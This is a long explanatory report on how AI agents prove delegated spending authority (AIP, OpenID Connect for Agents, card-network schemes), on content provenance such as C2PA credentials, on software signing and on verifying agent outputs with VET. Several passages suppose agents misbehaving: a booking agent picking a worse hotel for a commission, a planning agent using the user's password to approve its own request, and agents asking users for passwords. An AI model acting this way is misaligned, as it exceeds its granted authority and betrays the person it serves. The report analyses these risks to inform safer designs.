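An agent with a good record and a verified operator may still have no permission to spend a particular person's money. Suppose Priya lets a planning agent spend up to $400 on a trip to Lisbon. The planning agent passes the hotel booking to another company's booking agent, with a limit of $300. The booking agent tries to reserve a room for $260. The hotel might be able to use Agent Name Service to find out which company runs the booking agent, but it also needs to know whether Priya authorised the booking.

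Priya could give the planning agent her password, as many people do, but its purchases would look like her own. Saxe, Lombardo and colleagues (2025) argue in a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, that an agent should instead remain distinguishable from its user and prove what that user has allowed it to do.

### How access tokens handle the first step

OAuth, a widely used standard, already lets people give software limited access to an account without sharing a password. If Priya keeps her travel money with a payment company that supports it, the first step works roughly like this:

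1. The planning agent sends Priya to the payment company's own login page, so it never sees her password.
2. The page lists what the agent is asking for, and Priya approves it.
3. The company's authorisation server issues an access token, a string of characters that represents the permission.
4. The agent presents the token with each payment request, and the company checks it before paying.

Priya logs in and clicks, and the company's server vouches for her decision, so she signs nothing herself. To withdraw permission, she tells the company to cancel it. A token the agent already holds may keep working until it expires, unless the payment service checks with the server every time the agent uses it.

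Many OAuth permissions are too broad for this job because they allow something like "make payments" without limiting the amount. NIST points to a newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows finer limits. Another extension ties a token to a key the agent holds, so a thief who copies the token cannot use it.

The first step is fairly easy because the payment company issues and checks the token. The second step involves a booking agent and a hotel that may have no relationship with that company. The planning agent could forward its own token, but that would let the booking agent spend the full $400.

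*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) identifies three problems with using OAuth for such a chain. The hotel cannot check the payment company's tokens unless the two companies have arranged this beforehand. The planning agent cannot limit its token to $300 without going back to the server. And when the server exchanges one token for another, the new one carries no record of how the permission passed from Priya to the booking agent. The third point is slightly overstated, because OAuth's token-exchange standard has an optional field for earlier parties in the chain, but the hotel cannot rely on that field being filled in.

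Many systems lack even the first step, authentication. Prakash cites a 2025 security scan of about 2,000 MCP servers, which found that none required it.

### Signing each link in the chain

Prakash's alternative, the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), lets agents pass on part of their authority without returning to a server:

1. Priya's software signs a first block. It allows flight and hotel bookings, sets a limit of $400, permits at most two handovers and expires after 30 minutes.
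2. The planning agent adds a second block, signed with its own key. This names the booking agent, allows only hotel bookings, lowers the limit to $300 and gives a reason, such as "two nights in Lisbon".
3. The booking agent sends both blocks to the hotel with its request.
4. The hotel's software looks up the signers' public keys and checks the signatures. It also checks that the second block grants nothing beyond the first, that the permission covers hotel bookings and that it has not expired.
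5. After the booking, the booking agent can add a signed record of the result and the cost.

If the planning agent had written $500 in the second block, the hotel's software would have rejected the chain. Authority can only shrink from one link to the next, and the hotel can confirm this without contacting Priya or her bank.

However, the $400 limit applies to each permission separately, not to total spending. The planning agent could permit a hotel-booking agent to spend $300 and a flight-booking agent to spend another $300. Both chains of permission would be valid, and Priya could end up owing $600. The hotel-booking agent could also use its permission again at a second hotel. Prakash leaves the software that runs the agents to add up the spending, which is a serious gap for a travel budget because Priya cares about the total.

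AIP also handles the withdrawal of permission poorly. It relies mainly on permissions that expire within an hour, and its software does not yet check for cancelled keys. If Priya changes her mind after five minutes, the booking agent can still spend her money for another 25 minutes. If the trip takes three days to plan, the permission has to be renewed repeatedly, and her software would presumably do this without asking her.

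*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) extends OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, and has an authorisation server control every step. To bring in the booking agent, the planning agent goes back to the server, which checks that the planning agent has the authority it wants to pass on. The server then issues the booking agent a new token, which can list who granted what to whom, and when.

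The hotel must check that each step links to the one before, that it trusts every issuer in the list, and that each step's permissions fall within those of the previous step. The steps don't have to be signed individually, and if they aren't, the hotel relies on the server for an accurate history. The rule that permissions can't expand from one step to the next explicitly covers permissions such as "book hotels". A dollar limit would go in a separate set of constraints, which the hotel must also enforce.

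In the usual model of digital credentials, an issuer gives a holder a credential and a verifier checks it. The third design, from *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026), adds a delegate, who acts for the holder. For example, a bank issues Priya a credential confirming who she is. She signs a separate grant to the planning agent, which signs a narrower one to the booking agent. The hotel's verification service traces both grants back to Priya's credential and makes the booking agent prove that it holds the key named in its grant.

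Each grant also has an entry in a status service. Priya can cancel a grant by changing its entry, and the hotel has to check a recent copy of the entry before accepting the booking. If the hotel cannot get one, it normally refuses the booking. Cancellation therefore takes effect much faster than under AIP, but an outage at the status service can block legitimate bookings.

| | AIP | OpenID Connect for Agents | Four-party model |
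|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues permission | the user's software, then each agent | an authorisation server at every step | the user, then each agent |
| Who checks it | the seller | the seller, which must trust every issuer | a verification service acting for the seller |
| What can only shrink | permissions, spending limit and expiry time | permissions | permissions |
| How the user withdraws it | mostly by waiting for it to expire | through the server, with details left open | by changing an entry in a status service |

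### What the checks cost

Checking a chain takes very little time. On one Apple computer, Prakash's software verified a single-step permission in 0.05 to 0.19 milliseconds, depending on the programming language, and a chain with five handovers in under one millisecond. In a test with two agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP took 2.35 milliseconds of the total of about 2.7 seconds. The model took nearly all the rest to generate its answers.

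Saavedra Martinez's prototype took an average of 58.6 milliseconds per request over 1,200 artificial requests, and each extra link added about 14 milliseconds. The two sets of times are not directly comparable, because the second covers the whole request, including status checks. The prototype also used a local file instead of a blockchain and skipped the signature check for one of its two credential formats. Nagabhushanaradhya's paper presents a specification, not an experiment.

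Prakash also reports that AIP blocked all 600 attempted attacks, but these were six types of attack run 100 times each, so the result is closer to six passed tests than to 600. Ordinary signed tokens blocked four of the six types. The other two broke rules that AIP itself introduces: a limit on the number of handovers and a requirement to give a reason for each one. A dishonest agent could satisfy the second rule by entering any word.

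Speed is therefore unlikely to hold these designs back. A bigger obstacle is that the hotel needs a reason to care about the signature at the start of the chain. The hotel can quickly verify that Priya's key signed the permission, but she is a stranger, and the signature does not show that she has $260.

### Card networks as paid vouchers

Card networks solved this problem for ordinary purchases long ago. Priya's bank knows who she is, approves the payment and earns a fee from it, so unlike the SecurID helpers, it is in effect paid to vouch for her. The network's rules determine which bank or seller bears the loss if the payment is fraudulent.

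The networks are now extending this arrangement to agents. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, and Mastercard has a scheme called Agent Pay. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026), Mastercard wants agents to pay with tokenised versions of shoppers' chosen cards. A tokenised card is a substitute number that the network can link to the real one. The planning agent would hold the substitute, and the bank could cancel it without replacing Priya's card.

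Every card payment also goes to her bank for approval. If the bank knew about the $400 limit, it could add up the payments and refuse the one that took the total over the limit, however many booking agents were involved. This would fill the main gap in AIP, but it would let the bank see everything the agents buy.

It is less clear who is liable when an agent makes a mistake or exceeds its authority. Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, find no settled answer. They consider payment systems the best existing infrastructure for tracing a transaction to a person, and warn that if an agent pays from an anonymous cryptocurrency wallet, there may be nobody to hold liable. Their question is legitimate, although both have a professional interest in better records and more arbitration, since Fisher heads a ledger company and McCormack heads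 the American Arbitration Association.

US law caps a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but a purchase doesn't count as unauthorised if the buyer had the cardholder's actual or apparent authority. If the planning agent booked a $900 suite, Priya could argue that she had never agreed to it, and her bank could reply that she had given the agent her card. A signed record of the $400 limit would help her in that dispute. If the agent instead booked a $260 room in the wrong city, her case would be weaker and the record would do little to help, because the price was within the limit.

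Few people seem to be using AI agents to pay so far, and companies are signing up faster than consumers. Hobart-Williams (2026) reports in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, expected agentic commerce to remain "very small" relative to Visa's whole business over the following year. Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners and planned to double that number within months.

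The best available estimate, from research that Mastercard cited in July 2026, is that agents "mediated" 0.4% of global online purchases by number and 0.2% by value. A person may still have confirmed many of these purchases, and the estimate does not show how many went through the card networks' new schemes.

In PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026), Visa's CEO, McInerney, says consumers use AI to shop but do not yet let agents control the payment. Visa's protocol was only a year old in October 2026, so low use may reflect its age as much as any reluctance. Visa expects businesses to let agents pay before consumers do, particularly by automating invoice payments.

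### NIST's position

NIST wants companies to build on existing standards. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues lists OAuth, OpenID Connect and several systems for managing software identities as candidates for NIST's project, but none of the three delegation designs above. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, which suggests that the problem matters to many organisations.

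In August 2026 NIST recommended giving each agent narrow, short-lived permissions and its own identifier, linked to the person or system operating it. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and in October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

Priya's case is among the harder ones for NIST, because a hotel has little control over an agent that a customer brings. NIST notes that the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is doing early work on ways to link an agent's credentials to its user. In its concept paper, NIST also asks the public how an agent might convey the intent of its actions and how to tie those actions to a human's approval.

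### What a valid chain leaves unproved

A valid chain proves that certain keys signed certain permissions, but not that Priya approved them or understood what she was approving. If the planning agent has her password, it may be able to log in and approve its own request. NIST warns that agents can request passwords and other sensitive information through an MCP feature intended for asking users how to proceed.

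The chain also doesn't prove that the agents did what Priya wanted. Suppose the booking agent picks a poor hotel at $299 because the hotel pays it a commission. The price is under $300, the purpose field still reads "two nights in Lisbon", and every signature is valid. The hotel is supposed to check the chain, but it profits from the booking and has no reason to object, so its checks protect it from non-payment much better than they protect Priya from a bad deal.

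Prakash acknowledges that AIP does not stop an agent from misusing a permission while staying within its limits. By default, the final record of the work does not guard against this either, because the booking agent signs the record of its own work. AIP lets the planning agent or an outside auditor check the result and countersign, but does not require it.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* sets the more demanding goal of keeping delegated authority consistent with the intent of the person who granted it. This is difficult to check by machine because people rarely write down everything they intend. Priya, for example, never said that the hotel should be clean. Fisher and McCormack raise the legal side of this problem. Contract law assumes that a human weighed the terms before committing, and an agent that applies a person's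 general instructions at high speed leaves little evidence that anyone did.

### Whether people will read what they approve

People's past use of trusted contacts gives little reason to expect careful review. Most of the people who collected codes in Microsoft's trial had to look up whom they had named, and some of the students in Markert and colleagues' study had named themselves. These people had to make only one decision, about friends they knew well, whereas AI agents could ask for decisions every day about software that most users don't understand.

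People are more likely to approve requests carelessly when they receive them often. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which a criminal who has someone's password sends login requests to their phone until they approve one to make the requests stop. Agents that ask too often could train people to click "allow" to keep the work moving. Saxe and colleagues expect users to face thousands of requests, which is plausible because an agent that asked 20 times a day would ask 7,300 times a year. Brainard and colleagues' worry about "lazy vouching" applies here too.

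Phone apps provide some evidence of how people treat permissions. In a 2012 study of Android users, Felt and colleagues found that only 17% paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation, and 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what such permissions meant. Android's lists were long and technical, and refusing them meant giving up the app, so this is probably close to a worst case.

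Priya's permission is easier to understand than most permissions on an Android phone. Nearly everyone knows what $400 means, and people may read a request more carefully when it involves their own money. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, expects shoppers to gain confidence in agents gradually by using them (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time*, 2026). That seems likely, but someone whose agent has made 50 good purchases may well approve the 51st without reading the request.

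One remedy is to ask for approval less often. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves an agent's planned actions together instead of one at a time. Priya might approve a single plan with dates, a city and a total, and hear from the agent again only if it needed to change the plan. She would have fewer chances to catch a mistake, but might actually read the one request she received. A spending limit enforced by her bank would protect her even if she didn't read it.

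## Proving where content and software came from

Priya's bank can limit what her booking agent spends, but it cannot tell her whether the hotel's photographs show real rooms or whether an AI tool added the sea view. Provenance systems try to answer such questions by attaching a signed record to a photograph or software. A camera or program usually signs the record automatically, so nobody has to ask a friend to sign it.

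### How Content Credentials work

The main standard for images, video and audio is Content Credentials. An industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has developed it since 2021, and its members include Microsoft, Adobe, Google and the BBC. Suppose the hotel photographs a room with a Google Pixel 10 phone and then uses an AI editor to put the sea outside the window:

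1. The phone writes a record of how it took the picture, computes a fingerprint of the image and signs both.
2. The editor adds a second record, which notes the use of generative AI and lists the original photograph as an "ingredient". It signs the new version.
3. The hotel uploads the picture to a social media platform. The platform can keep the record, use it to display a label, or strip it out.
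4. If the record survives, Priya's software checks the signature and recomputes the fingerprint. Any change to the picture since the last signature will break the match.
5. The software also checks that the signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list.

Anyone can sign a record, but checking software should show it as trusted only if the signing certificate is on C2PA's trust list. C2PA (2025) cites the lists behind website certificates as a precedent. To get a listed certificate, the maker of a camera or editing software must put the product through a conformance and security evaluation. C2PA began with a temporary list, then froze it on 1 January 2026 in favour of an official one with stricter rules.

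The signer vouches for how an image was made, not for what it shows. A genuine photograph of a better hotel would have a valid credential, and so might a photograph of an AI image on a screen. C2PA's *FAQs* state that faking credentials would require breaking current cryptographic standards, which is too strong. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its credential service after a photographer found that one of its cameras would wrongly sign a picture that combined a new exposure with an older, unsigned image. This did not require breaking the cryptography. Nikon then revoked the certificates it had issued.

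Records also depend on each other. If Priya has the edited picture but not the original, her software can confirm only that the editor checked the original's credential, and she has to trust the editor's report of the result.

Apple (2026) gives this weakness as a reason for building Apple Reference Image, which it introduced on the iPhone 18 Pro. The camera sensor itself signs the pixels before the phone's software can handle them. Apple's servers then turn the raw data into a viewable picture and sign the picture, in a way meant to stop even Apple from seeing it. Two timestamps, from before and after the shot, show roughly when it was taken. The photographer has to switch the mode on, and MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reports that it was not available for taking pictures in the EU or China at launch. Developers quoted in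 InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) objected that somebody could still photograph a screen.

### Who signs and who displays

Signing is spreading fairly fast. Google (2025) built Content Credentials into the Pixel 10's camera, and TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* (2026) reports plans to add them to video from the Pixel 8, 9 and 10. OpenAI's and Google's AI generators attach C2PA records to their output. Google also adds an invisible watermark, SynthID, which Nvidia, OpenAI and ElevenLabs have agreed to use. A watermark sits in the pixels or the sound, so it can survive when a platform discards the attached record.

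Platforms have been much slower. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a clip with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a credential and posted it to eight platforms, all of which stripped the credential. Only YouTube told viewers anything, and its notice was in a description they had to click to open.

Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, has run two larger tests of whether platforms label AI content by any method. In October 2025 Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second test in March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos:

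| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved in five months. Some of the remaining failures are technical. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* explains that Meta's generator marks its images with an older kind of metadata. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, apparently because they did not check for that kind of metadata.

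Technical mismatch cannot explain all of the labeling failures. In the first test, Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, although each company was both the voucher and the relying party. Labels protect viewers but may make posts less appealing, and platforms earn money from posts that people watch. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

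None of these tests measured whether viewers noticed the labels. The best evidence comes from *Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 911 people judged social media posts with one of ten label designs or none. Labels made people more likely to believe that a post was AI-generated, but did not significantly change whether they would like, comment on or share it. The participants had been asked to evaluate the posts, so people scrolling on a phone would probably notice a small label less often.

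Some people do check where content came from. SecurityBrief reports that users had run Google's check for AI content in the Gemini app 50 million times by the spring of 2026. That is substantial use, although Google has not said how many people ran the checks. Google has since added checks of Content Credentials to Gemini, with plans to extend them to Search and the Chrome browser (Google, 2026). A check built into the browser would not need the platform's cooperation, but it would find nothing if the platform had already stripped the record.

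### What a missing credential shows

Very few images on the web have a C2PA credential. By July 2026, IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, had found credentials on 15 of the 6,845 images it checked on a sample of websites, or 0.22%, according to its *C2PA content credentials*. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site. Each of the 15 credentials was signed by OpenAI, IPTC, Adobe or Canva, so none came directly from a camera maker. One no longer matched its image, which typically happens when a website's delivery network recompresses the file.

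At such low rates, the lack of a camera credential says almost nothing about a photograph. Suppose half the pictures Priya sees are fake, and fakes never have a valid camera credential. The chance that a picture without one is fake then depends on how many genuine photographs have one:

| Genuine photographs with a credential | Chance that a picture without one is fake |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
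| 95% | 95% |

In the first row, Priya learns nothing from the missing credential. Checking therefore has little value until nearly everyone signs and nearly every platform keeps the record. PGP had a similar problem, since its users gained little until the people they wrote to had joined.

Wide adoption of C2PA would harm some people who don't use it. The World Privacy Forum warns that content can look less trustworthy simply because it lacks C2PA data, which would hurt anyone with an old phone or a good reason to remove the data. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary maker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but her editing software, which her distributors require, supports C2PA and asked for her name and email address when she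 installed it. The danger comes from what a particular product adds to the record, since C2PA's core standard does not identify people, though some groups are developing extensions that do.

A publisher that wants people to recognise its work has more reason to sign. The British government began trialling credentials on some of its own content in October 2026, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. A reader who knows that a department signs everything it publishes can reasonably be suspicious of an unsigned video in its name, even if few others sign.

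### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems new to the market from that date, and on 2 December 2026 for those already on it, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

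Those who use such systems professionally have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The law firm Cobalt notes that nobody has to mark content that was already in circulation before 2 August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

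Masnick writes that the rules have already led Anthropic to watermark the text its Claude models produce. He objects that a mark meaning only "some AI was used" does not distinguish deceptive content from the work of people who use AI because of a disability or because English is not their first language.

Article 50(2) applies to the companies that make generators, and does not itself require social media platforms to show the mark. California's law, as signed in October 2025, requires large platforms to let users see provenance data from 1 January 2027 and forbids them from knowingly stripping it out. Since September 2025, China has required AI companies to label their output and platforms to check for those labels. Indicator also lists India, South Korea and Vietnam among the places with labelling rules in force or on the way.

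Both of Indicator's tests came before the European deadlines, so they may understate how much AI output is now marked. People who want to deceive can still use software that adds no mark, such as a modified open model on their own computer.

### Why Python's package index dropped PGP

Signing has a longer history in software, where its adoption is also easier to measure. Programmers build most software partly from packages, ready-made components they download from public indexes. For years, PyPI, the main index for Python, let developers upload a PGP signature with each package.

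PyPI stopped accepting these signatures in May 2023. Donald Stufft, one of its administrators, explained that developers had uploaded about 50,000 signatures in the previous three years, using 1,069 different keys. About 30% of the keys were not on the major public key servers, and nearly half of the rest could not be meaningfully verified, which left 36%. Even if all the signatures had come from those remaining keys, they would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that period.

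PyPI let developers sign their packages, but it did not check who owned a key, and pip, the usual installation program, ignored the signatures. Developers who signed therefore did extra work for a check that almost nobody carried out.

In November 2024 PyPI introduced attestations that a build service can create automatically. A project that publishes through GitHub, for example, gets them like this:

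1. The developer tells PyPI once which GitHub project and which automated build process may publish the package.
2. For each release, GitHub's service builds the package and confirms to a certificate authority which project and process it is running for.
3. The authority issues a certificate that lasts only minutes. The service uses it to sign the package, and a public log records the signature.
4. PyPI checks that the certificate matches the developer's settings before accepting the attestation.

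The developer never has to create, store or replace a key, and GitHub's standard publishing tool adds the attestation by default. PyPI reported in its review of 2025 that 17% of that year's uploads had one. Because this is a share of uploads, not packages, projects that release often count many times. Even so, automatic attestations had spread much further in about a year than PGP signatures had in many years.

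It is less certain how much people rely on attestations. PyPI checks every attestation when it is uploaded, but pip did not check them when the system launched, so most people who installed a package got no direct protection.

In December 2024, attackers tampered with the build process of Ultralytics, a popular AI package, and published two malicious versions. Both had valid attestations because the project's real build process had produced them, and investigators used those records to work out where the malicious code had entered. The attackers then used an old access token to publish two more versions, which had no attestations. That was a warning sign because the project normally attests every release, whereas a missing credential on a random photograph means almost nothing. The maintainer behind the XZ attack could also have obtained valid attestations for his malicious releases.

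### Who signs changes to code

Attestations cover finished packages, but developers can also sign each commit, a recorded change to a project's code. Git, which most developers use to track changes, lets anyone enter any name and email address for a commit, and GitHub uses the address to link the commit to a profile. Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues, in *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (2025), showed this by publishing a commit in their own test project under the name of Dependabot, GitHub's automated updater, and GitHub displayed it like a genuine one.

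They then examined nearly 25.9 million commits in 50,328 widely used projects (their introduction gives 50,628). Only 15.7% of the commits had a signature, and GitHub had made most of those itself:

| Signer | Signed commits | Share of all signatures |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, for changes made on its website | 2,961,704 | 73% |
| Developers | 1,101,672 | 27% |

Since 2017 GitHub has automatically signed changes that people make through its website. Developers chose whether to sign the remaining commits, and they signed 5.0% of them. More than 95% of committers had never signed anything, and 72% of projects had no signed commits. These programmers work on important software, so unfamiliarity with computers cannot explain the low rate.

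The totals include many old commits from before signing was common. About half of new commits in 2023 had a signature, counting signatures made by GitHub itself. But occasional signing gives little protection, because a forged commit stands out only if the real developer signs every commit, and just 2.0% of committers did.

Signatures can also mislead when the signer's identity is weakly verified. Holtgrave and colleagues found that contributors' email addresses used 4,107 internet domains that nobody owned any longer. An attacker could buy one, confirm an old contributor's address with GitHub, get credit for that person's work and then add validly signed commits of their own.

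GitHub's signature is a form of institutional attestation. It shows that a change came through GitHub's website, and it relies on GitHub having checked the account. Signing takes GitHub almost no effort, while each developer would have to set up and look after a key.

### Proving which agent configuration produced an output

Proving where an AI agent's output came from is harder still. Agent Name Service does not check that operators run the version they declare. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) try to close this gap in *VET Your Agent*, noting that developers have already impersonated their own "autonomous" agents for financial gain.

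Their system, VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), is meant to let an outsider check an agent's output without trusting the host, the person or company whose computers run it. Suppose investors give money to a trading agent because its host promises that a particular AI model makes every decision. VET would check a decision roughly like this:

1. The host publishes an identity document, which lists the model, the agent's tools, the code that turns the agent's data into requests, and a method for checking each part. A fingerprint of the document serves as the agent's identity.
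2. When the agent consults the model over the internet, the host and an independent notary set up the encrypted connection together. Neither can complete it alone, so the host cannot invent the model's reply. The notary never sees the contents.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the conversation.
4. The host shows investors the parts they need and hides secrets such as its password for the model.
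5. The investors' software checks the notary's signature, confirms that the request and reply fit the identity document, and compares the reply with the trade.

For public information such as share prices, VET can use a method with less overhead. The agent sends its requests through a proxy, a relay that runs on secure hardware and attests to what passed through it. The data passes through the proxy unencrypted, so this method suits data that nobody needs to hide.

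The researchers measured how long one message took with each method:

| Model | No proof | Proxy | Notary, 1st message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 4.7 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |

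Grigor and colleagues describe the slowdown from notarised messages as typically under threefold, but it grows during a conversation because each request repeats everything said so far. The first message took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long as usual. The 32nd took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long, and four of the five models exceeded threefold. An agent could limit the delay by summarising older messages. The models tested are no longer current, but faster models would increase the relative slowdown, because the extra time depends on the length of the conversation and not on the size of the model.

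A few seconds hardly matter for occasional decisions. The researchers' trading agent took 5.8 seconds on average to make a notarised decision, against 4.2 seconds through a proxy. They chose the notary for the model because it kept the agent's instructions and password private. Proving the model's entire computation mathematically would remove the need to trust the company that runs it, but would take far more computing power. One such proof took about 15 seconds per step for a network with only 61,000 parameters, roughly a million times smaller than a modern language model.

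VET moves trust away from the host, but investors must still trust the notary, and they must trust the model's provider to run the model it advertises. If the provider quietly substituted a cheaper model, every proof would still pass.

The host can also influence the results by running the agent repeatedly and publishing only the answer it likes, or by presenting an old proof as new. Suppose the host wants the agent to buy a token that the host owns, and the agent has a 10% chance of recommending it on any run. If the host runs the agent ten times, it has about a 65% chance of getting at least one genuine recommendation to buy, with a valid proof.

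## Which explanations fit the cases, and whether they apply to AI agents

Proofs like VET's are too new to have a record of use. The older schemes have a patchy record, but it allows a rough test of why people do or don't vouch. The last row of the table is for AI agents publicly rated under ERC-8004. Its figures come from *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

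| Scheme | Enrolment | Use | Reliance | Who pays | Who gains | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery contacts (Facebook, Apple, Google) | unknown | unknown | the company itself | friends, in time | account owner, company | no |
| PGP web of trust | about 15% of keys | unknown | unknown | signers | people writing to the key's owner | no |
| Linux kernel keys | nearly all account holders | for new accounts and keys | kernel.org, Torvalds | colleagues | developer, project | yes |
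| Vouch | unknown | unknown | Ghostty; others unknown | maintainers | maintainers | if a project says so |
| Wallet guardians | unknown | unknown | the wallet's program | guardians, in time | wallet owner | Argent requires one, which may be Argent |
| Proof of Humanity | over 17,000 in two years | one vouch per applicant | few services | applicants, vouchers | applicants | yes, to join |
| BrightID | unknown | unknown | unknown | users | services that count people | unknown |
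| Website certificates | hundreds of millions of sites | 81% of page loads (2020) | all major browsers | site owners, authorities | visitors, site owners | in effect, by browsers |
| Content Credentials | 0.22% of sampled images | unknown | patchy | makers of cameras and software | viewers | EU requires some mark on AI output |
| PyPI attestations | 17% of uploads (2025) | automatic | PyPI; installers unclear | GitHub, PyPI | people who install packages | no |
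| Card networks' agent schemes | unknown | unknown | banks, some sellers | banks, for a fee | shoppers, sellers | no |
| ERC-8004 ratings | over 170,000 agents | over 150,000 ratings | unknown | reviewers, a few cents or less | rated agents | no |

The unknown cells limit the conclusions we can draw. Low uptake is well documented for PGP signatures and Content Credentials, but it is still a guess for recovery contacts and wallet guardians. Mangipudi and colleagues asked 331 people to rate wallet recovery methods, but did not measure whether people use them.

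Kernel.org refuses accounts to developers without signatures, and browsers warn visitors away from sites without certificates. Both schemes have high enrolment, which suggests that demand matters. But kernel developers also know each other's work, and certificates are now free, so a dozen cases aren't enough to isolate a single cause. It is more informative to find the cases that fit each explanation best and worst.

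### What a rescue is worth

People may skip vouching because it takes effort now and rarely, if ever, benefits them later. Herley (2009) made the general argument in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users who ignore security advice are often being sensible. Advice is worth following only if the effort it takes is less than the harm from an attack multiplied by the reduction in the chance of that harm. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours cleaning up. Advice that stopped the attack completely would save the average user six minutes a year, so following it should take no more than about one second a day.

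Most advice fails this test. Herley estimates that a minute a day spent checking web addresses for signs of phishing is 164 times the time the average user loses to phishing. Security experts tend to picture the worst case, though most users lose nothing in a given year.

The same calculation applies to trusted contacts. Suppose an account owner has a 1% chance each year of needing them, would lose $300 without them, and would recover the account with their help half the time. The contacts are then worth $1.50 a year (0.01 × $300 × 0.5), or about six minutes at $14.50 an hour, the rate Herley used for people's time.

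People name their contacts once, whereas they have to check web addresses repeatedly. If naming contacts took ten minutes, the benefit would outweigh the effort in under two years, so effort alone is a weak explanation even here. But most owners can already recover an account through an emailed link. If that link works in nine lockouts out of ten, the contacts add a benefit worth only 15 cents a year, or about 37 seconds of the owner's time, and few people would bother for that.

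For a wallet holding $50,000, the same odds make guardians worth $250 a year, or 17 hours of the owner's time at Herley's rate. Effort cannot explain why an owner would go without them. Yet most of the wallet owners in an earlier survey kept their whole key in one place, and most also worried about losing it.

Fear of the guardians might explain why owners don't name them. If naming guardians raised the yearly chance of theft by half a percentage point, the expected loss would also be $250, which cancels the benefit. The break-even point is the same for any wallet size, because a larger balance raises the gain and the loss equally. An owner who thinks guardians add more than a 1 in 200 chance of betrayal or trickery each year is therefore right to refuse them.

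The best evidence for the effort explanation is the students who quit when an unfamiliar website asked them to name three friends, and the best against it is the wallet owners.

*Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson, 2018) tested whether people really weigh effort against risk like this, using a simulated bank account that held up to $5 of real money. Participants were told the chance of being hacked and how much protection a second login step would give. They chose the better option, taking the value of their time into account, in slightly more than half of cases, and more often when the risk was high. In the medium-risk groups, the share of better choices rose from 58% in the first round to 69% in the second.

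Nobody tells wallet owners the odds this clearly, so their real decisions are probably worse. Redmiles and colleagues also found that people tended to stick with their first choice. This makes defaults such as Argent's ready-made guardian and GitHub's automatic attestations important.

### Asking friends and exposing them

Asking for help can be embarrassing. The best direct evidence is Guo and colleagues' text-message study, in which simply not wanting to was a more common reason for refusing to ask for help than for refusing to give it.

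Choosing guardians may also be awkward. Mishra and colleagues suggest that some owners choose the guardians their friends would expect rather than the people they trust most, and later hesitate to drop anyone. In their example, an owner has forgotten every guardian, and an ordinary scheme would reveal to about 61 people that they had not been chosen. These worries are reasonable, but Mishra and colleagues infer them from general research on friendship and did not measure how many owners are put off by them.

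Code signing counts strongly against the social explanation. Most programmers never sign their changes, even though they can do so without asking anyone. Kernel developers need signatures from colleagues, and they ask for them.

Another worry is that vouching reveals who knows whom. PGP's public signatures are the clearest case, and a thief with a list of wallet guardians would know whom to trick. Fixed rules also help the thief. Mishra and colleagues point out that anyone can look up how many guardians HTC's or Argent's design requires.

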